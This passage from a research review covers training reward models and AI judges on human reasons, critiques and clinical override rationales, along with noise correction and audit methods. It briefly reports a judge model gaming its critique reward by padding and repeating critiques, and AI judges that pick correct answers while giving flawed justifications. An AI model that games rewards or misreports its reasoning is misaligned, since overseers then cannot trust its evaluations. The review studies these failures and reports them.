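The method in the second row resembles that of Just and colleagues in that it adds a term for the reason without restricting the rest of the reward. The second-row method helped only with camera images, while ReCouPLe helped in all three settings. ReCouPLe's gain in the middle setting was little more than a point, probably because the wider range of tasks had already made colour a poor guide.

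The method worked well even when most of the reasons were missing. On the harder of the two tasks, accuracy was 82% with a reason for every pair and 78% with a reason for only a quarter of them. A model trained on that task without reasons reached 54%. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy to 87%.

#### What happens if the reason didn't drive the choice

Software, not people, generated all of these reasons. In the colour experiment, it always preferred the larger cube and gave size as the reason, so every reason was true and had determined the choice. In a second set of experiments, the software scored behaviour on components such as grasping or avoiding a collision. It then picked a reason at random, favouring the components that had contributed most to the winner's lead. If grasping contributed two points and collision avoidance none, it would cite grasping 88%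 of the time. Even these noisier reasons were tied far more closely to the decision than a doctor's choice from a menu of reasons is likely to be.

ReCouPLe depends more than the other methods do on the stated reason being the one behind the preference. Suppose a person prefers a robot's path because it is fast but gives "safer" as the reason, and the path is also safer. A model that only had to predict the reason would still learn something true. In the strict version of ReCouPLe, training would also remove speed's influence on the comparison, although speed is what the person cared about. A looser version lets other features differ, as long as the stated one accounts for more of the preference. This version did better when choices had many different reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reliable rationales and that real ones may be noisy.

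#### Reasons from a person watching a robot

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used reasons from real people, though with a simpler method. Its data are 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road vehicle driving to a goal. For each pair, a person chose the better clip and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

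A small neural network learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons. Predicting the reasons encourages the network to represent features such as the distance to obstacles, but the reward does not have to depend on them. The method is therefore closer to that of Just and colleagues than to ReCouPLe. The researchers also tested a smoothing term, unrelated to the reasons, that discourages large or sudden changes in the reward.

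They then trained driving policies on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned human reward. In the table, "success" is the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision, and "preferred" is how often the policy was preferred in blind comparisons by three annotators.

| Reward model trained on | Success (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Preferred (0.1) | Preferred (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
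| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Smoothing alone did better on every measure in the table than adding reasons to choices, although adding reasons looks impressive, especially to the annotators. Adding reasons to smoothing improved only one of the four measures, the vehicle's distance from obstacles. That may matter more than the success rate to someone who ticked "safe clearance". With so few runs, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

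The researchers trained on the ticked reasons without checking them, though some would have been easy to check. The simulator records how close the vehicle came to an obstacle, so software could have compared the clearance in the two clips whenever a person ticked "safe clearance".

### A human critique as a standard for the model's critique

Reward models that write critiques can choose the right answer for the wrong reason, as in the example about the French Revolution. If such a model has a sound reason for its choice in 60% of the pairs and guesses on the rest, it chooses correctly 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices are guesses with made-up critiques. This rarely happens in mathematics, because a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number.

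In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues measured how often model judges write a flawed critique when they choose correctly. The critique was flawed for 26% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% of those by a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. All three models date from 2025, so the figures may be lower for current ones.

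"Flawed" here means that Gemini 2.5 Pro found too little in common between the judge's critique and the human annotator's. A critique that identified a real fault the annotator had missed could therefore count as flawed.

#### Can an AI model tell whether a critique is sound?

If AI models could recognise sound critiques on their own, developers wouldn't need human critiques for this purpose. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 AI-written critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. They asked three models, which newer ones have since overtaken, to judge each critique directly. They then had the same models extract the main points from the AI critique and the human critique and measure the overlap.

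| Model | Right when judging alone | Right when comparing with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

All three models did better with comparison. GPT-4o mini got 13 out of 49 right, much worse than guessing, probably because it approved nearly every critique and most were flawed. If so, rejecting every critique would have been right about 36 times, the same as Gemini's score when judging alone.

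The test is too small to give precise rates, and a current model might do much better alone. The test also shows only that agreement with the human critiques predicted the researchers' labels well, not that the critiques were correct.

#### The reward

The researchers measured overlap with F1, which combines the share of the model's points that match the human critique (precision) with the share of the human's points that the model found (recall):

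F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge then receives this reward during training:

- −1 if its output is in the wrong format
- 0 if it chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and F1 is above 0.5.

The bonus λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the annotator made two main points. A judge that makes three points, including both of the annotator's, has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8, so it earns the bonus. If only one of its three points matches, F1 is 0.4 and it doesn't earn the bonus. The researchers trained the judge with GRPO, so the bonus matters most when every attempt chooses the right answer, because then only the critiques give a basis for preferring one attempt to another.

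The judge learned to exploit the reward. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it listed as many faults as possible. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually began repeating the same critique, so they told the scoring model to check for repetition.

Most preference datasets have no human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model on the pairs that had them to predict the reward for the rest. They kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. In one test, having critiques for half the data worked about as well as having them for all of it. But giving the reward only on that half, with no predicted reward for the rest, was worse than using no critiques at all.

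#### The gains

The bonus slightly improved the smaller judge's accuracy on all seven tests, raising the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, which doesn't match the seven scores beside it.) Giving the bonus even when the judge chose the wrong answer lowered the average to 62.8%.

The benefit was larger when the researchers used the judge to train another model. Four AI models compared that model's answers with those of a model trained using a judge without the bonus. On average, they chose the first model's answers 52% of the time and the second model's 39%, even though the first model's answers were shorter. Critiques from the judge with the bonus used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

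Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a stricter method, splitting each annotator's explanation into separate reasons and counting how many a judge finds. In one example, two sets of advertisements were supposed to promote a product called Tips in under 100 characters. The annotator objected that the losing set never named the product and exceeded the character limit, among other things. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the right set, but o3 found three of the annotator's four reasons, while o3-mini praised the emojis and found none of the four.

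The best of the 19 models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, found only about 40% of the annotators' reasons. This figure measures how many of the annotators' reasons the model found, not how many of its own reasons were right. Each model could give only five reasons, and some that didn't match may have been true points the annotator hadn't mentioned. A second human might not have closely matched the first one's list either.

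Their reward is a score for how well the judge's reasons match the human's if the judge's choice is right, and 0 if it is wrong. The score is higher when the shared reasons come early in the judge's list. If the annotator gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. A right choice with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0, but would still get 1 under the other formula. Training with this reward raised accuracy by three points on one test of judges and seven on another, compared with training on the choice alone.

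The paper calls a right choice made for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals, and hidden goals aren't needed to explain o3-mini's preference for emojis.

#### Treating the annotator as correct

Both reward formulas treat the human critique as correct. The critiques come from HelpSteer3, whose collectors checked whether annotators' ratings agreed but didn't check every claim. If an annotator objects to a correct date, a judge that repeats the objection still gets credit for it if it also chooses the preferred answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on high-quality critiques, and that these critiques may not suit people in other regions or cultures.

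The annotator's reasons need not be the ones that decided their choice, because a true fault is worth finding either way. But the critique needs to be fairly complete. Suppose an annotator mentions only one fault, and a judge finds it along with two other serious ones. The judge's precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it misses the bonus. A judge that found only the annotator's fault would get the bonus.

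## What inaccurate reasons do to a trained model

The harm from inaccurate reasons depends on whether their errors follow a pattern. Random errors weaken what a model can learn from the reasons, but more data makes up for much of the loss. When the errors are systematic, the model learns something false, and more data makes it more confident in the mistake instead of correcting it.

### A label that is true less than half the time

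Suppose doctors override 1,000 alerts, 300 of them because the alert was wrong, meaning the danger didn't matter for that patient. In the other 700 cases, the alert was sound and the doctors had some other reason. Doctors pick "Not clinically significant" for 80% of the wrong alerts, but also for 40% of the sound ones, perhaps because that option is near the top of the menu.

| | "Not clinically significant" | Another reason | Total |
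|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alert | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Sound alert | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The label is true in only 240 of 520 cases (46%). A model trained as if the label were always true would learn that 52% of these alerts were wrong, when only 30% were.

Labelling errors do less damage to comparisons between alerts than to the total. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on software for drug discovery, shows that if labelling errors occur at the same rates in two groups, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fixed fraction of its true size. In this example the fraction is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If alert A is wrong in half of its overrides and alert B in a tenth, doctors will pick the label for 60% of A's overrides and 44% of B's. A still looks worse, but the gap is 16 points instead of 40, so a team would need about nine times as many overrides to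 be equally sure of it.

Random errors also slow learning. In simulations for *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), a program took longer to settle on a good strategy as noise replaced more of the feedback. Wu's reward models, trained on randomly swapped labels, lost much of their margin before they lost much accuracy.

Now suppose that alert B interrupts doctors at a bad moment, so they pick "Not clinically significant" for 70% of its sound warnings, while the rate for A stays at 40%. The label now appears on 71% of B's overrides and 60% of A's. A model trained on these labels would learn that B is the worse alert, although A is wrong five times as often. Adding ten thousand more overrides with the same bias would not correct the mistake.

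### Recovering the true share

An audit can correct the total. Let θ be the true share of wrong alerts, s the rate at which doctors pick the label when the alert is wrong, and f the rate when it is sound. The share of overrides with the label is then

p = sθ + f(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.52 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.30.

To get the 80% and the 40%, experts have to judge from the charts, without relying on the stated reason, whether each alert in a sample was wrong. They then count the labels in each group. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests in which an AI model marks the answers.

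The correction gives a total but doesn't show which reasons are true, and the 280 false labels look exactly like the 240 true ones. A developer who deleted 280 of the 520 labels at random to match the total would keep about 111 true labels and 129 false ones.

### When the correction fails

If the audit is a random sample of the same 1,000 overrides, the formula is unnecessary, because the share of wrong alerts in the sample already estimates θ, and does so more precisely. With 100 audited charts, counting the wrong alerts gives 30% plus or minus about 9 points, while the formula gives 30% plus or minus about 24. The formula is useful when a hospital wants to reuse an old audit for later months or other wards, provided the two rates stay the same.

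The rate at which doctors pick the label for sound alerts may vary between wards. Suppose that on a busy ward only 10% of the overridden alerts are wrong, but doctors pick the label for 60% of the sound ones. The label then appears on 62% of overrides, and the formula, which still assumes a rate of 40% for sound alerts, estimates that 55% of the overridden alerts were wrong. On a careful ward with the same share of wrong alerts, where doctors pick the label for only 10% of the sound ones, the formula gives −58%. The negative estimate is obviously impossible, but the 55% estimate is harder to recognize as an error because it looks reasonable.

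*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption. It applies error rates from 164 hand-checked pairs to 65,704 pairs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction will be inaccurate if errors are more common in risky or widely seen items and the checked sample doesn't reflect that. A hospital would have this problem if it audited the simplest charts. Auditing each type of alert separately would help, but each type would then need its own sample.

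The formula also becomes unreliable when the two rates are close together. Suppose doctors pick the label for 42% of wrong alerts and 40% of sound ones, and 30% of the alerts they override are wrong. The label will then appear on 40.6% of overrides. Because the formula divides by the difference between the rates, 0.02, a chance rise of one percentage point, to 41.6%, moves the estimate from 30% to 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning for AI judges. If the rates are equal, no formula can recover the share of wrong alerts from the label, because the label carries no information about whether an alert was wrong.

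### Critiques corrupted on purpose

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of error affect a model. An AI model drafted descriptions of short videos. Trained annotators, all experienced in making video or similar content, wrote critiques saying what was wrong and how to fix it, and a model used the critiques to revise the drafts. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage good critiques in one of three ways.

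- It made them inaccurate, for example by changing "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is wearing blue, not white".
- It made them incomplete by deleting a necessary correction.
- It removed the fix, leaving only "the man is not wearing white".

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version. The table shows how closely each trained model's captions matched the reference captions, scored by shared word sequences, and how often the model rated a corrected caption above the draft, where guessing gives 50%.

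| Training data | Caption score | Rated the better caption higher |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 12.0 | 50.9% |
| With inaccurate critiques | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| With incomplete critiques | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| With critiques that offer no fix | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| With human critiques before the final check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| With human critiques after the final check | 18.2 | 89.8% |

Inaccuracy did the most damage, leaving the model no better than chance at judging captions. It still wrote captions no worse than those of the model that had seen no critiques, so the inaccurate critiques seem to have been useless for writing captions but not harmful. Just and colleagues found a worse effect when they shuffled or reversed rationales, perhaps because those rationales were entirely wrong, while each inaccurate critique here could still make several good points.

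The full training data also included labels marking the better caption, which the captions-only data lacked, so the table can't show how damaged critiques compare with labels alone. Gemini produced the errors, and tired annotators may make different ones.

Incomplete critiques did more harm here than critiques that offered no fix. This is a problem for override reasons, because a doctor who picks one item from a menu leaves out everything else that was wrong with the alert.

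### Learning to write boilerplate

A system that learns to write reasons by imitating reviewers will probably write the ones they give most often. Suppose that 40% of the reasons for one alert are "will monitor" and the rest are thousands of different remarks about particular patients. If the patient's record doesn't help predict which reason a reviewer will give, the model will assign "will monitor" a probability of about 40% and each of the others far less. Software that prints the most likely reason will then print "will monitor" every time, even though the Boston prescribers who gave that reason did the monitoring about a third of the time.

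None of the studies described here trained a model on override reasons, so this is an inference. The closest evidence comes from software that learns to review code from pairs of code changes and human comments. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) read 383 such pairs from a widely used dataset of 117,739 and judged 184 (48%) unsuitable for teaching a model to give useful feedback.

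Of the 184 comments, 98 proposed no change, and over half of those were questions. Another 25 were unclear. The remaining 61 may have been good, but they depended on something outside the code shown, such as another part of the file. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on these 61 learns to guess. The same could happen with a doctor's reason. If she writes "family says he never took it" after an unrecorded phone call, the comment may be true and specific, but a model given only the chart would learn to invent phone calls.

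Centellas-Claros and colleagues didn't train a model, though they cite earlier work in which generated reviews were often generic. Cleaning the data is also difficult. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, report that vague comments remain in such datasets after standard cleaning. When Centellas-Claros and colleagues asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to pick out the unsuitable pairs, the models did only modestly better than chance, and describing the types of problem in the instructions hardly helped. A current model might do much better.

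Rewriting the comments is another option. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) compared a model trained on 20,000 original comments with one trained on reworded versions of them. The second model's output was closer to its reference comments. However, the reworded comments may be more uniform, which would make them easier to predict without making them more useful to a programmer.

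### Learning the plausible factor

A reviewer may give a plausible reason for rejecting the machine's advice that isn't what drove the decision. A model trained on that reason will presumably learn the factor the reviewer stated. No experiment described here tests this directly, because doing so would require knowing what really drove each decision.

Learning from inaccurate reasons wouldn't always make a model worse. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right gave other qualities as their reasons, and a model that learned to prefer good knitting would be more useful than one that learned to prefer whatever is on the right. Doctors in Alabama overrode allergy alerts just as often when the patient had no earlier dose on record as when there was one. A model trained only on their choices would learn that earlier doses don't matter. If the doctors had all written "tolerated before"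 and the model had learned to treat that as their real reason, it would have represented the doctors less accurately but been better at identifying when to ignore an allergy alert.

Inaccurate reasons harm a model when the reviewer had a good reason but didn't record it. A doctor might withhold a drug because the patient looked frail, but select "Patient prefers current plan" because the menu has no option for frailty. The model then learns to rely on a preference the patient never expressed and learns nothing about frailty.

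#### When explanations help a model

Even an accurate explanation may not direct a model to the right factor. Hase and Bansal (2021) studied this with an artificial puzzle in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*. A model was given a row of 20 numbers and had to predict whether one number appeared more often than another. The first two numbers in the row determined which pair to count. An explanation listed two pairs, only one of which mattered, and the second number in the row indicated which one. The model could look up explanations from earlier rows with the same first number.

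With 5,000 training examples, the model got about 62% right without explanations and 98% with them. With 50,000 examples and no explanations, it got only 87% right.

The researchers then arranged the training rows so that both pairs always gave the same answer, as when every larger box is also red. On new rows where the pairs could disagree, accuracy was only about 75%, roughly what a model would get by relying on either pair. Explanations that named only the correct pair didn't help, even when the two pairs were unrelated in training. The model seems not to have learned what those explanations meant. Hase and Bansal used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Current models are far better at following explanations, so this failure may be rarer now.

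They concluded that explanations help when they supply something the model can't easily infer from the case itself, and when the model can interpret them. In their set-up, an explanation also had to be relevant to other cases and contain some clue that let the model find it again. During training, the part that looks up explanations and the part that uses them each had to work reasonably well before the other could learn. On three real datasets, explanations produced no statistically significant gain. With 5,000 examples from one of them, accuracy went from 84.8% to 85.0%.

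The reason "Will monitor" fails the first condition, because a model could guess it from the drug names. "Lives alone, can't get to the lab" might pass, if it appears nowhere else in the chart and other patients have the same difficulty.

### Applying a local complaint too widely

A reason can be true, and can be why the reviewer rejected the advice, but still mislead a model that applies it to cases the reviewer wasn't thinking of. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 100 pieces of feedback, each meant only for certain situations. One was an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with just the code. The researchers measured how much better a 7-billion-parameter model followed the feedback where it applied, and how much the model's behaviour changed where it didn't.

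| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the instructions | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DPO on examples where it applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Their method, C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

An ideal method would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because changes for the worse offset changes for the better in the first, while the second counts changes in either direction. Still, the first and third methods clearly apply the feedback far more widely than intended.

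C3PO reduces this by also training the model on questions where the feedback doesn't apply. GPT-4 writes one set of questions to which the feedback applies and another that only looks related, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The researchers add a third set on unrelated subjects. The model learns to follow the feedback on the first set and keep giving its original answers on the other two.

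The feedback in this experiment specified where it applied, but complaints from real users usually don't. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model decide whether each complaint in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It judged that 47.9% should, and a person who checked 165 of its verdicts agreed with 86% of them. A typical complaint that shouldn't apply to everyone comes from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan. A model that learned from this complaint without the filter might leave cheese out of pasta recipes for all users.

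Overgeneralisation may also explain why training on the content of complaints lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' models on longer, more detailed requests, in the worst case from 52 to 32. The researchers suggest that models trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely, or that this kind of training helps only with easier tasks.

Override reasons depend at least as much on the setting. An intensive care doctor who selects "inaccurate warning" may mean that she doesn't need the warning because her patients are on heart monitors all day. A model that applied her reason to patients at home would switch off a warning they need. None of these experiments used clinical reasons, but a two-word menu entry would not make a model more careful.

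### Losing the evidence that would correct the mistake

The suppression bias that Singh and colleagues describe starts with advice that is hard to carry out, and it cuts off the evidence that could correct it. Bad luck alone can also start a bias of this kind.

Suppose that clinicians accept a good recommendation 70% of the time, and the software drops any recommendation that fewer than half of the first ten clinicians accept. Chance alone will eliminate about 5% of such recommendations. If a random fifth of the records are also wrong, with some acceptances recorded as overrides and vice versa, the recorded acceptance rate falls to 62% and the software drops about 13%. These mistakes go undetected because the software never makes those recommendations again. A bad recommendation that gets through by luck stays in use and keeps collecting overrides, so that mistake can still be detected. Random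 errors in the records therefore bias the software systematically against giving advice.

Researchers who study learning call this the hot stove effect, a term from a 2001 paper by Denrell and March. *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (2020) describes the same effect and calls the resulting beliefs self-confirming. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias appears even if a bad experience only makes people try something less often. A hospital that shows an unpopular recommendation half as often as before would therefore still have the problem, though presumably a milder one.

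In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), AI agents kept written notes on what they had learned about a simulated world. One agent wrongly noted that placing blocks didn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. The agent had written the false reason itself, but an inaccurate comment from a reviewer, stored in the same kind of file, could well have the same effect.

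The closest evidence comes from recommendation software. In simulations for *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021), a program that suggested papers to cite was retrained repeatedly on users' responses to its suggestions. It offered fewer and fewer papers from outside the user's field. The narrowing stopped when papers that users had been unlikely to see were given more weight. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) points out that random recommendations would also break the feedback loop, because past ratings don't influence them. Random recommendations are harmless with films, but a hospital could randomise only between options that doctors already consider acceptable. It is still only an inference that clinical software that learns from overrides narrows its advice in this way.

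### The case for imperfect reasons

The alternative to an imperfect reason is usually no reason. In the example with 1,000 overrides, if no reasons are recorded, every override has the same 30% chance of involving a wrong alert. The reason "Not clinically significant" raises that chance to 46%, and any other reason lowers it to 12.5%. A team that can check 100 charts would find about 30 wrong alerts by choosing overrides at random and about 46 by choosing from those marked "Not clinically significant", even though that reason is false more often than not.

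A developer can use the same figures in training by counting each override that carries the label as 46% of a wrong alert and each of the others as 12.5%, rather than treating the label as true. The weighted counts add up to the correct total of 300 wrong alerts. The percentages come from an audit, so this works only to the extent that the audited rates hold for the new data.

Experiments also show that flawed reasons can help. Hase and Bansal shifted each number in their explanations at random by up to two in either direction, so that most explanations were wrong in some detail. The model still got around 92% right, compared with 62% without explanations, because it could compare several explanations and the errors tended to cancel out. The errors wouldn't have cancelled out if every number had been two too high. In Cen and colleagues' study, human critiques that nobody had double-checked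 gave clearly better results than captions alone, but much worse results than double-checked critiques.

A model trained only on labels can also end up with bad reasons. Wang and colleagues found AI judges that chose the right answer but gave flawed critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this problem by taking general criteria from human critiques and applying them to data that has only preference labels. It reports gains on seven tests of judges.

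Don-Yehiya and colleagues make the strongest case for noisy user feedback. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions and had another model plant four kinds of error in them, one at a time. For example, it changed a command to delete inactive accounts into one to delete all accounts. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback about the error. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints.

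| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose reward model usually preferred answers written without the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges. When the larger model had resolved a real complaint only with feedback, an AI judge that could also declare a tie preferred the improved answer in 34% of cases. A judge that can't detect the problem without help will often prefer the more polished answer.

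The argument is convincing for the planted errors, where the researchers knew what was wrong and their automatic measure of success agreed well with human checks (a kappa of 0.81). It is weaker for the real complaints, where the kappa was only 0.24. An answer counted as fixed if it addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint, whether or not the user was right. The experiment also tested revision, not training, so it doesn't show that a model would learn the right lesson from the same feedback.

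Developers can use unreliable critiques fairly safely when they can check the result. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model learns from a weaker model's critiques, some of which are misleading. A critique stays in the training data only if it leads to a correct answer and passes a separate check that it is relevant and useful. The second check matters because the strong model might have corrected its answer despite a useless critique. A developer could check the relevance of a reviewer's reason for an override immediately, but would have to wait for the patient's outcome to attempt the correctness check.

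## How to audit the quality of reasons

An audit can start with easy checks of whether the reasons are true, then examine whether they drove the decisions and whether they help a learner. Someone who hasn't seen the reasons should separately judge whether each override was appropriate, because a convincing reason may make a bad decision look acceptable.

### Checking whether reasons are true

Software can search the log for reasons with no content. It can count blanks, single letters and strings such as "CCCC", and measure how often reviewers keep the default or pick the top option. It can also flag text that one reviewer has entered for many patients. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a later version of CoS-E, a public collection of human explanations, about 20% of the explanations come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the questions.

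A flag should lead to a closer look, not automatic deletion, because the same reason, such as "INR booked for Thursday", may be true of forty patients. Response time is also weak evidence, since an experienced doctor may need only a few seconds. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, the website blocked pasting and checked replies for minimum length and varied wording, yet the justifications for unnoticed swaps still matched the genuine ones in length and timing. Log checks can therefore catch people who are just filling in a form but will mostly miss those who sincerely give a wrong reason.

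Next, auditors should compare factual claims with the record as it stood when the reviewer decided. If a doctor wrote "INR low" at ten o'clock and a high result arrived at two, her reason was true when she wrote it. Auditors should therefore hide later entries while they check facts, and restore them only to check whether reviewers did what they promised.

Auditors should set a deadline for each promise before they open any charts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is a useful template. It allowed one week for a tacrolimus test, two for digoxin and twelve for lithium. An audit that uses these deadlines has to leave out recent overrides, because a promise to test lithium isn't broken until twelve weeks have passed. In that study a pharmacist read all 338 charts, a physician independently read 80 of them, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

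#### How many charts to read

The pharmacist found the promised test in 43 of 121 cases, or 36%. If a share p comes from n randomly chosen cases, a rough 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Here the square root is about 0.044, so the margin is 8.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 27% to 44%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the auditors would need about 350 promises to monitor.

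The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but two overrides by the same doctor are usually more alike than two by different doctors. If each doctor contributes m cases, and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same doctor, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3 and the 121 cases came from about 60 doctors with two each, the factor would be 1.3 and the interval would be 26% to 45%. If they came from 15 doctors with eight each, the factor would be 3.1 and the interval would be 21% to 51%, about what 39 independent cases would give. Spreading the same number of charts across more doctors is therefore better because it narrows the interval.

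These intervals cover only chance. Reading more charts wouldn't correct for a sample drawn, like this one, from the most frequent overriders.

### Testing whether the reason drove the decision

Auditors can confirm from a chart that a patient took both drugs last year, but not that this influenced the doctor's decision. To test that, they have to check whether decisions change when the stated factor changes, or study how people explain decisions they didn't make.

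| Test | What it can show | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blind repeat review | Whether a reviewer makes the same decision for the same reason again | Reviewers' time, and they may remember the case |
| Like cases in the log | Whether decisions vary with the stated factor | Cheap, but the cases may differ in other ways |
| Changed cases | Whether the stated factor affects decisions | Writing realistic cases, and judging them without the pressure of a clinic |
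| Planted swaps | Whether a reviewer will justify a choice they didn't make | Deception, which may also alter later choices |
| Inferred features | Whether choices go along with the stated factor | Needs many choices and can't prove cause |

A hospital could run a blind repeat review by showing a doctor one of her old cases with the name and dates changed and her original decision hidden. If she reverses the decision, her first reason probably wasn't a settled rule. If she repeats both the decision and the reason, that is only weak evidence that the reason mattered, because she may habitually override the machine and give the same favourite explanation.

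Auditors can compare similar cases without giving reviewers extra work. For example, staff at the Alabama hospital, as a group, overrode allergy alerts equally often with and without an earlier dose on record. Auditors can make the same comparison for one doctor who often picks "tolerated before", if she has also seen enough patients who were new to the drug. But those patients may be sicker or have different allergies, so a difference in her override rate might have another cause.

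#### Changed cases

Auditors can test whether a stated factor matters to reviewers by writing two versions of a case that differ only in that factor, such as an INR of 1.8 in one and 3.4 in the other. If the override rate falls sharply in the second version, the INR matters to these reviewers. Each reviewer should see only one version, or see the two far apart, because two nearly identical cases in a row make the purpose obvious.

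Another approach is to vary many factors at once and estimate the weight of each. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) reviews medical studies that derive weights from made-up cases, known as vignettes. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) used this method with 35 British GPs, who were asked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug in each of 130 cases. The cases varied independently in 13 facts, or cues, such as age, diabetes and family history. The researchers estimated how much each cue affected each doctor's answers, then asked the doctors how much weight they had given it and compared the two.

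Thirty-one of 34 doctors said that a family history of heart disease had made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a statistically significant effect on the answers of only 7 of the 33 doctors with usable data. For diabetes, the figures were 28 and 20. Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but a cue they said they had used may not have affected their answers.

A doctor may still have used a cue whose weight was not significant. With 130 cases, the analysis could easily miss a standardised weight below about 0.15 (cholesterol, the strongest cue, averaged 0.38). It would also miss some conditional rules, such as considering family history only when cholesterol is borderline. And the doctors were describing their general policy after the whole task, which is harder than explaining one decision just after making it.

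Other studies found that people have more insight into their own decisions. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* found that most doctors relied on two or three of the eight cues and that the doctors had good insight into their own strategies. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the weights people reported correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, depending on the study. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described the method they had used to choose. An auditor therefore has to test the reviewers and decisions in question rather than assume that reviewers lack insight.

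When the reviewer is an AI model, auditors can repeat a case as often as they like without the model remembering it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such tests. In one case, a model misread a short program that picks random numbers, and the researchers tested the explanation that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. The model made the error in 26 of 30 attempts with the original program, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

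They count a claim that an edit changes behaviour as true if the rate of that behaviour moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moves by at most 15. They leave out everything in between, which is sensible because with 30 attempts per version, chance alone can shift the difference by up to about 25 points. They also filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviour that flips after trivial rewording. A full investigation of one behaviour costs $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model.

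Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity. None helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour, so the tools were no substitute for running the tests.

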